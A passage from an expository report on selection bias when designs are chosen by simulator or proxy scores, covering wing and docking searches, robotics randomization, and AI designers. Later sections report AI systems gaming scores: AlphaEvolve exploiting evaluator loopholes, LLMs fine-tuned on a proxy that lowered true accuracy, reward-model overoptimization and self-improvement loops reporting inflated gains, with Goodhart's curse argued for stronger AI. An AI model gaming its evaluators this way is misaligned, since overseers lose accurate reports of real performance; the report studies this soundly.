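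The same study measured how closely different methods' errors agree. Across the Mac1 molecules, AlphaFold 3's position errors correlated at 0.72 with Chai-1's, 0.52 with Boltz-2's and 0.45 with docking's. If errors in wing scores had such correlations, a second simulator would overstate the best of 1,000 wings by 3.3 points at 0.72 and by 2.1 at 0.45. The comparison is loose because a position error is a distance, which is never negative, so two methods can both have large errors in different directions. Large, flexible molecules are also hard for every method. Still, the figures support pairing docking with a co-folding model rather than pairing two co-folding models.

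### Randomized simulators

Robotics engineers often use domain randomization to create many related simulators from one. They draw settings such as masses, friction and delays at random from plausible ranges and train a policy to do well on average over many draws. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how much such training overstates performance.

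Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of policy $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be its average score over $n$ sampled settings and $J(\theta)$ its average over all possible settings. They define the simulation optimization bias as

$$b_n = E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

$b_n$ is the average amount by which the best score on the sampled settings exceeds the truly best policy's score over all settings. It can't be negative, because the best sample score is at least as high as the truly best policy's sample score, which on average equals that policy's score over all settings. In the earlier breakdown of the overstatement into regret and lead, $b_n$ is the average lead.

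The bias never rises as $n$ grows. Leaving out each of $n+1$ settings in turn gives $n+1$ groups of $n$ settings. A policy's average score over all the settings equals the average of its group averages. A single policy can't score higher on average across the groups than separate policies optimized for each group, so the best score on $n+1$ settings is, on average, no higher than the best score on $n$. The true optimum stays the same, so the bias can't rise. In the earlier example of choosing a number to match a random quantity with variance $v$, the bias and the regret are each $v/n$, so using ten times as many settings reduces both by a factor of ten.

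#### The SPOTA stopping rule

Engineers can't calculate the bias directly, because they don't know the truly best policy. Muratore and colleagues' training method, SPOTA, estimates instead how much a policy loses in settings it has not seen, and stops when the loss is small enough:

1. Draw a set of simulator settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
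3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. If the candidate wins in some setting, the reference's training has fallen short. Use a better reference policy for that setting if there is one, and otherwise count the gap as zero.
5. Resample the recorded gaps to find an upper confidence limit for their average. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more settings.

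The candidate that passes should lose no more than the threshold, on average, in new settings from the same distribution. The method takes a lot of computation because every round trains several policies and uses only one. If training produces weak reference policies, the estimated gap will be too small.

The researchers tested the trained policies on two laboratory machines without further training. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A policy trained on a single version of the simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but it succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Most of the policies trained with randomized settings worked, including policies from EPOpt, an older method without SPOTA's stopping rule. The trials are therefore good evidence for randomization but not for the stopping rule.

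#### Current practice

Randomization may make a policy too cautious for the real setting, because the policy has to cope with every setting. Muratore and colleagues had already found that EPOpt did somewhat worse in normal conditions in exchange for doing better in difficult ones, such as low friction. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice for this reason. Teams now prefer to measure the robot's physical properties carefully and build one accurate simulator. The measurements may not carry over to another simulator, so switching becomes very expensive, which Morgenstein and colleagues call simulator lock-in. Lock-in also leaves a team without a ready second simulator for checking its winning policies.

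They also object to training in the accurate simulator. A large humanoid needs strong motor responses to hold itself up against gravity, but random exploration with such responses quickly reaches the motors' torque limits, so the policy learns slowly. Instead, they first train a policy in an idealized simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits, along with a model that predicts how the robot's body will move. They then train a second policy in the accurate simulator to imitate the predicted movements, and run it on the robot. They describe one case, a walking policy for the Apollo humanoid, and give no success rates on the robot.

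This may well be a better way to train a policy, but it is not an independent check. The second policy is optimized in the accurate simulator, so its score there can be inflated, just like the score of a wing chosen using the second simulator. The team would need another simulator, or the robot, to measure the inflation.

### Physics that every version omits

For a design $x$ and simulator settings $\xi$, we can write the simulator error as

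$$\text{error} = c(x) + v(x,\xi),$$

where $v$ averages zero over the settings and $c$ is the same in every version. Averaging over more settings removes $v$ but leaves $c$ untouched. Unlike a wrong air density that affects every wing equally, $c$ can differ between designs, so an optimizer can exploit it.

Suppose a designer runs 100 versions of a flow simulation with different turbulence settings, all of which treat the wing as rigid. A very long, thin wing may score well in every version, although a real one would bend and lose much of its performance. The close agreement between versions would make the scores look more reliable than they are. Similarly, the learned simulator in the ANYmal D audit underestimated its uncertainty because its five predictions shared mistakes. Widening the range of turbulence settings would not reveal this error, so the designer needs a simulator that models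 bending, even if it is cruder in other respects.

SPOTA's stopping rule has the same limitation, because it compares policies only in versions of one simulator. If all the versions omit the same thing, a small gap between the candidate and the reference policies may only mean that the candidate exploits the omission about as well as they do.

Muratore and colleagues probably ran into such an omission. All their policies did worse on the real cart and pole than in simulation, and they suspect the cause was the cart's drive, where a plastic gear had worn badly. They had varied the gear's radius in simulation, but no version included the wear. They acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real machine lies within the range of simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee.

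## Choosing which designs to test and reporting the result

Running a second simulator takes few resources, but the designer eventually needs real tests and can usually run only a few. The designer can test the top scorers, test designs across a range of ranks, or run tests during the search to decide what to try next. The right choice depends mostly on whether the top scorers are sound, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

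### Top scorers or a spread of ranks

Suppose a designer has scored a million wings, with σ and τ both 2 points as before, and can run 20 tests with almost no noise. The designer builds whichever tested wing does best. The table gives that wing's average true performance, first for a simulator without artifacts and then for one where an artifact adds 15 points to the score of one wing in 10,000.

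| Plan | No artifacts | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Build the top scorer without testing | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| Test the top 20 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Test ten wings from ranks 1–100 and ten from ranks 101–1,000 | 33.0 | 32.4 |
| Test the top scorer, then decide where to use the other 19 tests | 33.8 | 32.5 |

Spreading the tests loses 0.8 points if the top scorers are sound and gains 2.4 points if they are artifacts. Testing the top 20 still helps if they are all artifacts, but it only finds the best of them.

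In the last plan, the designer first tests only the top scorer. With artifacts, that wing scores 47.1 on average, so the normal formula forecasts 36.0, but the wing truly achieves only about 28.5. Normal errors would almost never produce such a large miss, so the designer uses the other 19 tests on wings ranked 101–1,000. If the first result is close to the forecast, the designer keeps testing from the top. One test is enough here because nearly all the top scorers are artifacts with the same large error. If only some were artifacts, the designer would need several tests to find out.

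Lyu and colleagues simulated rank spreading for docking, with 100 laboratory tests per screen. They picked 20 molecules from each of five bands (ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000) and compared the result with testing the top 100. Spreading always gave a smaller share of artifacts, and in large libraries it reduced the share from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

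Spreading can still waste many tests, depending on how far down the ranking the artifacts extend. They would take up 20 of the 100 tests if they filled exactly the top 100 places, and 60 if they filled the top 10,000.

When the top scorers are sound, the number of hits lost by spreading tests across ranks depends on how quickly the hit rate falls with rank. Lyu and colleagues expect the loss to be small, because the best-scoring million molecules in a library of a billion may have very similar scores and roughly equal chances of binding. The flat part of the D4 curve supports this. For AmpC, the hit rate kept rising with the score, so spreading tests would lose more hits. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, 22.4% of the 1,296 molecules tested from the top 1% by score were hits. medchemash interprets the 47.7% rate for a set of 44 as the benefit of picking only the best. If that is right,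 a chemist who spread tests as widely as the full set would find about half as many hits per test as one who picked only the best.

Low-ranked molecules can still be valuable. Mailhot and colleagues note that one inhibitor from the same screen, with a $K_i$ of 460 nanomolar, ranked 391st among the tested molecules by docking score. The strongest inhibitor in the top 187 was about half as potent, at 860 nanomolar. This doesn't show that lower ranks are as good as higher ones, since the chemists tested many more molecules outside the top 187 than in it.

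In their own search, Mailhot and colleagues compromised by spreading their tests evenly, but only within the top 1 in 250,000 molecules, where earlier tests had found a consistently high hit rate. Of the 241 molecules they tested, 106 (44%) inhibited the enzyme with a $K_i$ below 400 micromolar. A team working on a new protein would not have those earlier tests to help it choose the range.

### How many tests a hit rate needs

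Finding one good design takes far fewer tests than measuring how often the simulator is right. If 22% of a group of molecules bind, ten tests have a 92% chance of finding at least one binder. But even with 44 tests, the observed hit rate has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 300 tests.

Liu and colleagues checked this by drawing smaller sets from their 1,521 tested AmpC molecules. The hit rate stabilized only when a set contained several hundred molecules. medchemash concludes from this that a screening campaign should test at least 100 molecules.

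Many docking campaigns test few molecules. *A database for large-scale docking and experimental results* (Hall, Tummino and colleagues, 2025) collects one laboratory's screens against 11 proteins. For five of the proteins, it has test results for fewer than 100 molecules. One of these is the serotonin transporter, with docking scores for 247 million molecules and test results for 13. If one molecule in five truly binds, 13 tests could easily find anywhere from none to five binders. So when two docking methods have each been tested on a few dozen molecules, a difference in their hit rates is often due to chance.

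### Testing during the search

Spreading tests over a list helps only if the list contains good designs. If all the candidates share the same flaw, the designer needs new ones, and test results can guide the search for them. Yang and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with *WingBench*. Each episode is one complete search, with up to 4,096 surrogate scores and 32 flow simulations, run one at a time. At several checkpoints, the optimizer recommends one wing, and a grade hidden from the optimizer measures how good the recommendation is.

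The flow simulation often fails, and 4,009 of 6,629 requests produced no score. The software may fail to build a grid around the wing, or the calculation may crash or run out of time. A recommendation counts as delivered only if the simulation works at all three flight speeds.

Yang and colleagues ran five optimizers ten times each on three tasks, with wings carrying a low, nominal or high load. Three of the optimizers use CMA-ES, a search method that draws designs from a normal distribution and moves the distribution toward the best ones. They differ in how they use the flow simulations:

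- **Fixed order.** The optimizer spends all its surrogate scores first, then simulates the 32 best wings in its archive in order of score.
- **Reranking.** The optimizer builds the same kind of archive but uses each flow result to choose which archived wing to simulate next.
- **Feedback.** The optimizer alternates between surrogate scores and flow simulations, and each flow result changes the wings it proposes later.

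A fourth optimizer uses feedback in the same way but generates wings by differential evolution, which combines existing designs. The fifth, SMAC3, learns only from flow simulations, without a surrogate. The table shows how many of ten episodes delivered a valid wing after 32 flow simulations, with the average lift-to-drag ratio of the delivered wings in brackets.

| Optimizer | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
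|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, fixed order | 0 | 4 (33.2) | 5 (32.1) |
| CMA-ES, reranking | 0 | 4 (33.2) | 5 (32.1) |
| CMA-ES, feedback | 6 (16.8) | 10 (33.0) | 10 (31.6) |
| Differential evolution, feedback | 10 (17.5) | 10 (31.1) | 10 (27.1) |
| SMAC3 | 9 (10.6) | 7 (17.0) | 6 (12.8) |

Reranking delivered no more wings than testing in a fixed order. At nominal load, 26% of the flow simulations in the fixed-order episodes succeeded. If successes had been independent, about one in 15,000 episodes with 32 simulations would have had no success. But six episodes out of ten had none, so the wings in an archive must have tended to fail together, which testing them in a different order could not change.

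Averaged over the three loads, the share of episodes in which CMA-ES delivered a wing was 57 percentage points higher with feedback than with reranking (95% interval 37 to 77). Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the feedback version also spreads its surrogate scores over the whole search. Even with feedback, no optimizer was best at every load. Differential evolution was more reliable at low load but found considerably worse wings at high load.

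The averages in brackets leave out the failures, so a designer who looked only at them would slightly prefer the archive methods. The omission matters more with very few tests. After four flow simulations at nominal load, the archive methods' delivered wings averaged about 33.2, but only three or four episodes in ten delivered one. CMA-ES with feedback delivered a wing in every episode, with an average of 28.7. A designer who can run only four simulations has to choose between reliably getting a mediocre wing and risking failure for a chance at a very good one.

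A failed simulation does not prove that a wing is bad. Yang and colleagues tried again to build grids for 1,913 failed wings, this time with more layers, and succeeded for 605. Time limits caused 31% of the failures in the comparison of optimizers. The delivery rates therefore depend partly on the simulation software and the computers it ran on.

#### Predicting failures in advance

A designer might need fewer tests if they could predict which wings will fail. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 wings from an existing collection. Given a random failing wing and a random working one from that collection, the classifiers identified the failing wing 65 to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 3,840 wings that the optimizers had proposed, the classifiers identified the failing wing 41 to 52% of the time at low load, no better than guessing, and 51 to 75%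 of the time at the other two loads.

This is partly because optimizers propose unusual wings. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the central 85% of the collection and tested them on the most extreme 15%, the figures fell to between 52 and 63%. A team that wants to predict failures during a search will probably need to retrain its classifier on failures from that search.

#### Training a surrogate on the right designs

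A similar problem arises when a team uses a slow simulator to train a surrogate. Hall and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 examples to predict AmpC docking scores. When they chose the examples at random, the predictions had a 0.83 correlation with the real scores. When they took 80% of the examples from the top 1% of scores and 20% from the rest, the correlation was 0.76, but the network was much better at finding the very top scorers and the true inhibitors.

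Even with a million random examples and a correlation of 0.86, the network's top 0.01% contained only 8.4% of the molecules that were really in the top 0.01%. Overall correlation is therefore a poor guide for choosing a surrogate if the designer cares only about the top of the ranking. The better training method requires knowing roughly which designs are in the top 1%, so a team would have to alternate between training and searching.

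### AI agents on the wing problem

Yang and colleagues also gave the wing problem to AI agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model. The agents could study a collection of existing wings, write and run code, query the surrogate and choose each wing to simulate. The researchers compared three ways of organizing the work. In open-ended research, the agent followed no set procedure. With reflection, it wrote a review after each result. With planning, four planners each proposed a two-step plan, and the agent carried out the first step of the plan with the highest predicted value.

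After four flow simulations the results were similar:

| Method | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research | 9 (17.2) | 10 (31.1) | 10 (27.8) |
| Planning | 10 (17.4) | 9 (29.3) | 9 (27.6) |
| Reflection | 10 (17.3) | 10 (29.8) | 10 (26.8) |

The clearest difference in quality was at nominal load, where open-ended research beat planning by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.2). This was one of six quality comparisons, and the interval is not adjusted for that, so the difference may be luck. With ten episodes each, even a perfect delivery record is compatible with a true delivery rate of only 69%.

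Yang and colleagues then let the open-ended agents continue to 32 flow simulations. The agents found at least one valid wing in every episode, and their best wings averaged 18.2 at low load, 33.0 at nominal load and 30.2 at high load. They beat all five optimizers at low load, matched the best reliable optimizer at nominal load and did somewhat worse than it at high load.

The comparison between agents and optimizers was unfair. The agents could study thousands of existing wings, while the four optimizers with a surrogate started from 62 earlier flow results, and the researchers didn't match total computation. They chose to extend open-ended research because it was ahead on two of the three tasks after four simulations, so some of its early lead may have been luck.

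The agents' figures are also for the best wing found, which the agent did not always recommend. Its last recommendation was the best valid wing in only 20 of 30 episodes, and in two episodes it was a wing that had failed in the flow simulation, although valid ones were available. The valid recommendations lost little quality, averaging within 0.2 points of the best wings.

Some agents used their test results to correct the surrogate. One agent's first two wings had predicted ratios of 32.8 and 35.7, but the flow simulation gave 32.1 and 33.2. The agent then lowered its predictions for wings that were far from the existing collection. Its next wing reached 33.4, and the one after that was no better. Two results are very little evidence for a correction, but the idea is similar to shrinking a score more where the surrogate is less reliable.

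Another agent was misled by models it had fitted to the wing data as a second opinion. Partly because of these models, it postponed testing one family of wings. When it finally tested a wing from that family, the flow simulation gave 24.9. The surrogate had also predicted 24.9, while the agent's own models had predicted 22.9.

### The final check

If a design is chosen before it is tested, the result of a fresh test has no selection bias, because the test's noise did not influence the choice. Testing several designs and reporting the best result brings selection bias back, because test noise then also affects which design is chosen.

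Suppose the designer takes the 20 wings with the highest simulated scores out of 1,000 and measures each in a wind tunnel whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The wing with the best measurement will measure about 31.8, which is 1.1 points above its true performance of about 30.7. The tests still help, because the wing with the highest simulated score would have achieved only 29.6. But the designer should report either a second measurement of the winning wing or the first one after shrinkage.

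Selection bias can also return if the designer keeps testing until a design passes. Suppose a customer requires a ratio of 30, and the designer has five wings that each truly achieve 29. With the same noise, each wing has a 16% chance of measuring 30 or more, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five will. A report that mentioned only the passing test would be true but very misleading.

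The final test also has to provide new information about the error the designer is worried about, so rerunning the same simulator is not enough. *WingBench* reuses the earlier result as the final grade for any wing it has already simulated, which is reasonable when the flow simulation is the standard of true performance. An aircraft company would need a wind tunnel test, because the simulation itself could be wrong about how the real wing performs.

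### Adjusting for the number of trials

Financial analysts test investment strategies by simulating how they would have performed on past market data, a method called backtesting. They often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) warn that analysts can now backtest millions or even billions of strategies, and that the winner's performance will look too good unless they account for the number of trials. Their formula makes a winning result harder to accept as that number grows.

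The formula compares the winner with the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a web tutorial, gives this threshold as

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N e}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of independent trials, $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The bracket is an approximation to $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws. For 1,000 trials it gives 3.26, and the exact value is 3.24.

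The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-k_3\,SR+\frac{k_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right),$$

where $SR$ is the winner's ratio, $T$ is the number of returns in its record, and $k_3$ and $k_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of those returns. The denominator allows for returns that are not normally distributed. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, describes the method as a significance test whose threshold depends on the number of trials. Analysts usually look for a value above 0.95.

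Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the analyst tried only this strategy, the threshold is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.9996. It falls to 0.94 if the strategy was the best of 10, 0.70 if it was the best of 100, and 0.39 if it was the best of 1,000. The same backtest can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how many strategies the analyst tried, and the analyst may not have reported that number.

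A designer should not use the formula unchanged, because it treats all the variation between candidates as error. The scores of the 1,000 wings have a standard deviation of 2.83, so the threshold would be about 9.2 points above the average, which is exactly the lead the winner is expected to have. The winner's lead would then look like pure luck, even though half of it is real. If the designer instead uses only the error's standard deviation of 2, estimated from real tests, the threshold becomes a score of 31.5. The winning score of 34.2 is well above that, which is good evidence that the wings truly differ. The forecast for the winner is still the shrunken score of 29.6.

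The number of independent trials can also be hard to count when the candidates include near-copies or when the search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates. A count alone is informative for a screen, but a count for a search must be accompanied by a description of the search method.

### What a report should disclose

Hall and colleagues note that papers on large docking screens sometimes give scores only for the molecules that chemists made, or only for those that turned out to be active. A reader of such a paper can't estimate how reliable the scores are, because that requires the rejected candidates too. A report on a selected design should include at least the following:

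- **The candidates tried.** This means every design scored, including those from abandoned searches and earlier versions of the simulator. The shrunken forecast does not depend on this number, but it is still a useful check. The best of 1,000 wings should score about 34, so a winner that scores 44 is probably an artifact.
- **The selection rule.** The report should explain how the search proposed designs, which filters the team applied, and whether anyone chose designs by eye. It should also say whether the team fixed the rule before seeing the test results.
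- **The tests run.** The report should give all the results, not only the best one, and identify any test that the team ran after the final choice.
- **The failures.** Mailhot and colleagues selected 303 molecules, but their supplier could make only 241. The 106 inhibitors are 44% of the molecules tested and 35% of those selected. Both figures are correct, but a chemist planning a budget needs the second. *WingBench* similarly reports how often each method delivered a wing separately from how good the delivered wings were.
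- **The shrunken forecast.** The report should give this next to the raw score, with a range and the evidence behind the shrinkage factor.

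## What changes when the designer is a stronger AI

Suppose a team hands its wing search to an AI that is better at the job than the previous designer. The winning scores will probably rise, because the AI may propose better candidates, search through more of them, or find designs that the simulator scores too high. The table starts from the usual search of 1,000 wings, with σ and τ both 2 points, and changes one thing at a time. The last column uses the correction the team fitted to its earlier designs, which moves each score halfway back to 25.

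| What changes | Winning score | True performance | Overstatement | Forecast from the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 29.6 |
| The average candidate is 3 points better | 37.2 | 32.6 | 4.6 | 31.1 |
| The AI scores a million wings | 38.8 | 31.9 | 6.9 | 31.9 |
| The AI's wings all score 4 points too high | 38.2 | 29.6 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

Better candidates raise true performance and leave the overstatement unchanged. A wider search raises both. Moving to designs that the simulator overrates raises the score but not true performance. The three higher scores are within 1.6 points of each other, so a customer who sees only the score can't tell which change produced it. The old correction is right only for the wider search; the corrected score is 1.5 points too low for the better candidates and 2 points too high for the overrated designs.

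A stronger designer's candidates may also be more alike, because it avoids obviously bad ideas. If the average rises to 28 but σ falls to 1, the best of 1,000 wings scores 35.2 in simulation and truly achieves 29.4. The average candidate is 3 points better than before, but the winner is slightly worse, because selecting the top scorer gains less when the candidates' true performance varies less.

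### When the old correction stops working

When τ = 2, a score of 34.2 gives a forecast of 29.6. If the AI works on unusual wings for which τ = 4, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the same score gives a forecast of 26.8. If the existing wing achieves 28, a team that still uses the correction for τ = 2 will replace it with a wing that is probably worse.

The AI also reaches high scores quickly on such wings, needing only about 30 candidates to find one that scores 34.2. With 1,000 candidates, its winner scores 39.5 on average. The forecast for that wing under the old correction is 32.2, but its true performance averages 27.9.

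The team can detect the change by testing some of the AI's own proposals, chosen at random. If τ has doubled, ten tests have about a 92% chance of showing that the errors are larger than before (at the 5% significance level), and five tests have about a 73% chance. Testing more of the old designer's wings would not help, because the simulator's accuracy on those has not changed. The team would also have to repeat the check whenever the AI changes, which could be often if the AI is still learning.

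### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The web essay *Goodhart's Curse* applies it to AI systems that pursue a measurable stand-in for what people value. A system that searches hard for a high measured value will tend to find options whose measured value exceeds their true value, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A more powerful system searches a larger space and can exploit smaller flaws in the measure, so the problem should get worse as AI improves.

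The essay extends this argument to the Bayesian correction. If the prior or the error estimates are badly wrong for some designs, an AI that searches for the highest corrected forecast will tend to find those designs. For example, if the team believes that τ is 2 everywhere, the best forecast among the wings with τ=4 averages 32.2, compared with 29.6 for ordinary wings, so an AI that maximizes the forecast will choose a wing with τ=4 and end up with a worse wing.

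Learning more about the simulator does not solve this. Suppose an AI uses a surrogate to predict the result of a flow simulation, which approximates the airflow over a real wing. As the AI gathers data from the simulation, the surrogate predicts its results more accurately, but the simulation's own errors remain.

Learning can even remove the safeguard that uncertainty provides. At first the AI may avoid very long, thin wings because its surrogate's predictions for them are uncertain. But the simulation treats wings as rigid, so these wings score very well in it, and after enough simulations the AI predicts this correctly. It then proposes a wing that would bend in flight. The essay makes the same point about an AI that is cautious only while it is uncertain about its goal. The caution disappears once the AI knows exactly what the definition of the goal requires, even if people have defined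 the goal wrongly.

The essay acknowledges that nobody has written down the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies. If score and true performance are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy and usually gives a very good result. The theorems on heavy-tailed errors describe one way this can fail, but they assume that errors are independent of true performance, and a capable designer may make that assumption less realistic.

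### Training a designer on the score

In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) trained AI designers on a score that was quick to compute, then measured the designs' true performance. Each design was a short program that modifies the images used to train an image classifier. Its score was the classifier's accuracy after one pass through the training data, and its true performance was the accuracy after 20 passes.

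Two language models, OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each proposed ten programs for every dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on pairs of programs in which the second had scored higher than the first, and each model proposed 270 more. The researchers gave the ten top-scoring programs from each method the full 20 passes. The table shows the best result before and after fine-tuning.

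| Dataset | Model | Accuracy after 1 pass | Accuracy after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | OlympicCoder | 82.7% → 89.4% | 94.2% → 95.4% |
| SVHN | Qwen | 73.1% → 90.6% | 93.6% → 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | OlympicCoder | 47.1% → 59.0% | 87.3% → 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Qwen | 51.4% → 59.7% | 81.4% → 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | OlympicCoder | 16.3% → 24.5% | 54.4% → 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Qwen | 16.5% → 24.6% | 58.3% → 49.1% |

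Fine-tuning raised the score in all six cases but raised true performance in only three. The difference seems to depend on how well the score predicts true performance. Among the programs that received 20 passes, the rank correlation between score and true performance was 0.76 on SVHN and close to zero on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, both fine-tuned models produced programs that scored higher but performed worse.

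Each accuracy comes from a single training run, so the one-point fall on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The falls of 5.7 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-100 are less likely to be chance, but they may be only partly due to what the models learned, because the researchers picked the fine-tuned models' ten programs by score from 270, whereas the original models had proposed only ten.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

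An AI can also find flaws in a score it wasn't trained on. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a fixed evaluator scores them, and the model then rewrites the best ones further. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried this on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. But they also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

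One loophole appeared when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. For example, a function that was supposed to be positive could dip below zero between those points and still pass. Another loophole appeared in a geometry problem about equal distances, where the evaluator treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the problem's points in almost the same place, which made the differences between distances too small for the evaluator to detect.

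*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a similar problem with a simulator. The researchers wanted AlphaEvolve to find a function that tracks progress as a step-by-step procedure simplifies a singular point of a geometric object. In the first few runs, it found functions that used signals related to elapsed time, such as the number of objects the procedure had created. The researchers logged rule violations and plotted how the function changed at each step, which helped them recognize when a perfect score was due to weak tests or a flaw in the scoring.

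Mathematicians can often close these loopholes by checking the final answer exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used ordinary approximate arithmetic during the search, then rounded the solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could not favor the result. Later work has improved on the bound, but the method is a good example of verification keeping up with a strong search. When the check is exact, the verified score is the true performance and every improvement is real, but engineers have no such check for a real wing.

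### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can't check exactly whether people will like a chatbot's answer either, so they train a reward model, a surrogate that predicts which answers people prefer. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They found that gold reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence (the measure of selection pressure) and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

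More recent experiments have found the same pattern, but not on every dataset. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rises and then falls as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a decline on some datasets and none on others, so a team can't assume that a wider search will be safe on one dataset because it was safe on another.

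#### How much search the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true performance a designer can gain from a limited amount of preference data. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons in the data, $K$ the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true reward, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal, and the average gain over a typical answer satisfies

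$$\text{real gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from the data follows from the bound on the expected maximum. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the question. Since rewards are independent, the data give no information about any other answer, so the expected performance of those is only average. The system can at most pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ or less.

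For best-of-n selection, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$. Once n exceeds about $5.4\,pM$, the data become the tighter limit, and a wider search can't raise it. To keep benefiting from a wider search, the designer therefore needs the number of real comparisons to grow at least in proportion to n. This estimate shows how quickly the need for real data could grow, but it is too pessimistic for wings, because testing one wing also gives information about similar ones.

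The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each one found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. The peak reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse. The gold model is itself an AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would have liked the answers.

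Changing the selection rule may also help. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates this kind of exploitation when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. Other methods favor answers that resemble the reward model's training data, but *From Curiosity to Caution* warns that these methods can reject truly better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar.

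### AI systems that improve themselves

Hu and Tang studied self-improvement loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. Their results suggest that the share of reported progress that is real can fall as the system gets better. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, Qwen3.5-4B made a real gain of 37 to 39 percentage points on TREC, a question-classification task. Hu and Tang then restarted it from a good instruction it had written in an earlier run. The table shows the average of four runs for TREC and Banking77, a set of banking queries.

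| Questions used for selection | Task | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| 16 | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | TREC | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 256 | Banking77 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 questions, the loops reported large gains even when they could no longer reliably find improvements, and so did GEPA, a published system for improving instructions. When the researchers started GEPA from its own best program, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

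A stronger designer produced a larger real gain on TREC. The gain was 26 to 33 points when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, compared with 14 to 24 when the smaller model wrote its own. But using fewer questions still inflated the final scores more.

None of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tested beat keeping the top scorer whenever it looked better. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on TREC by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average, and a Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The simple rule may already have been strict enough, because a change had to beat the current version's inflated score.

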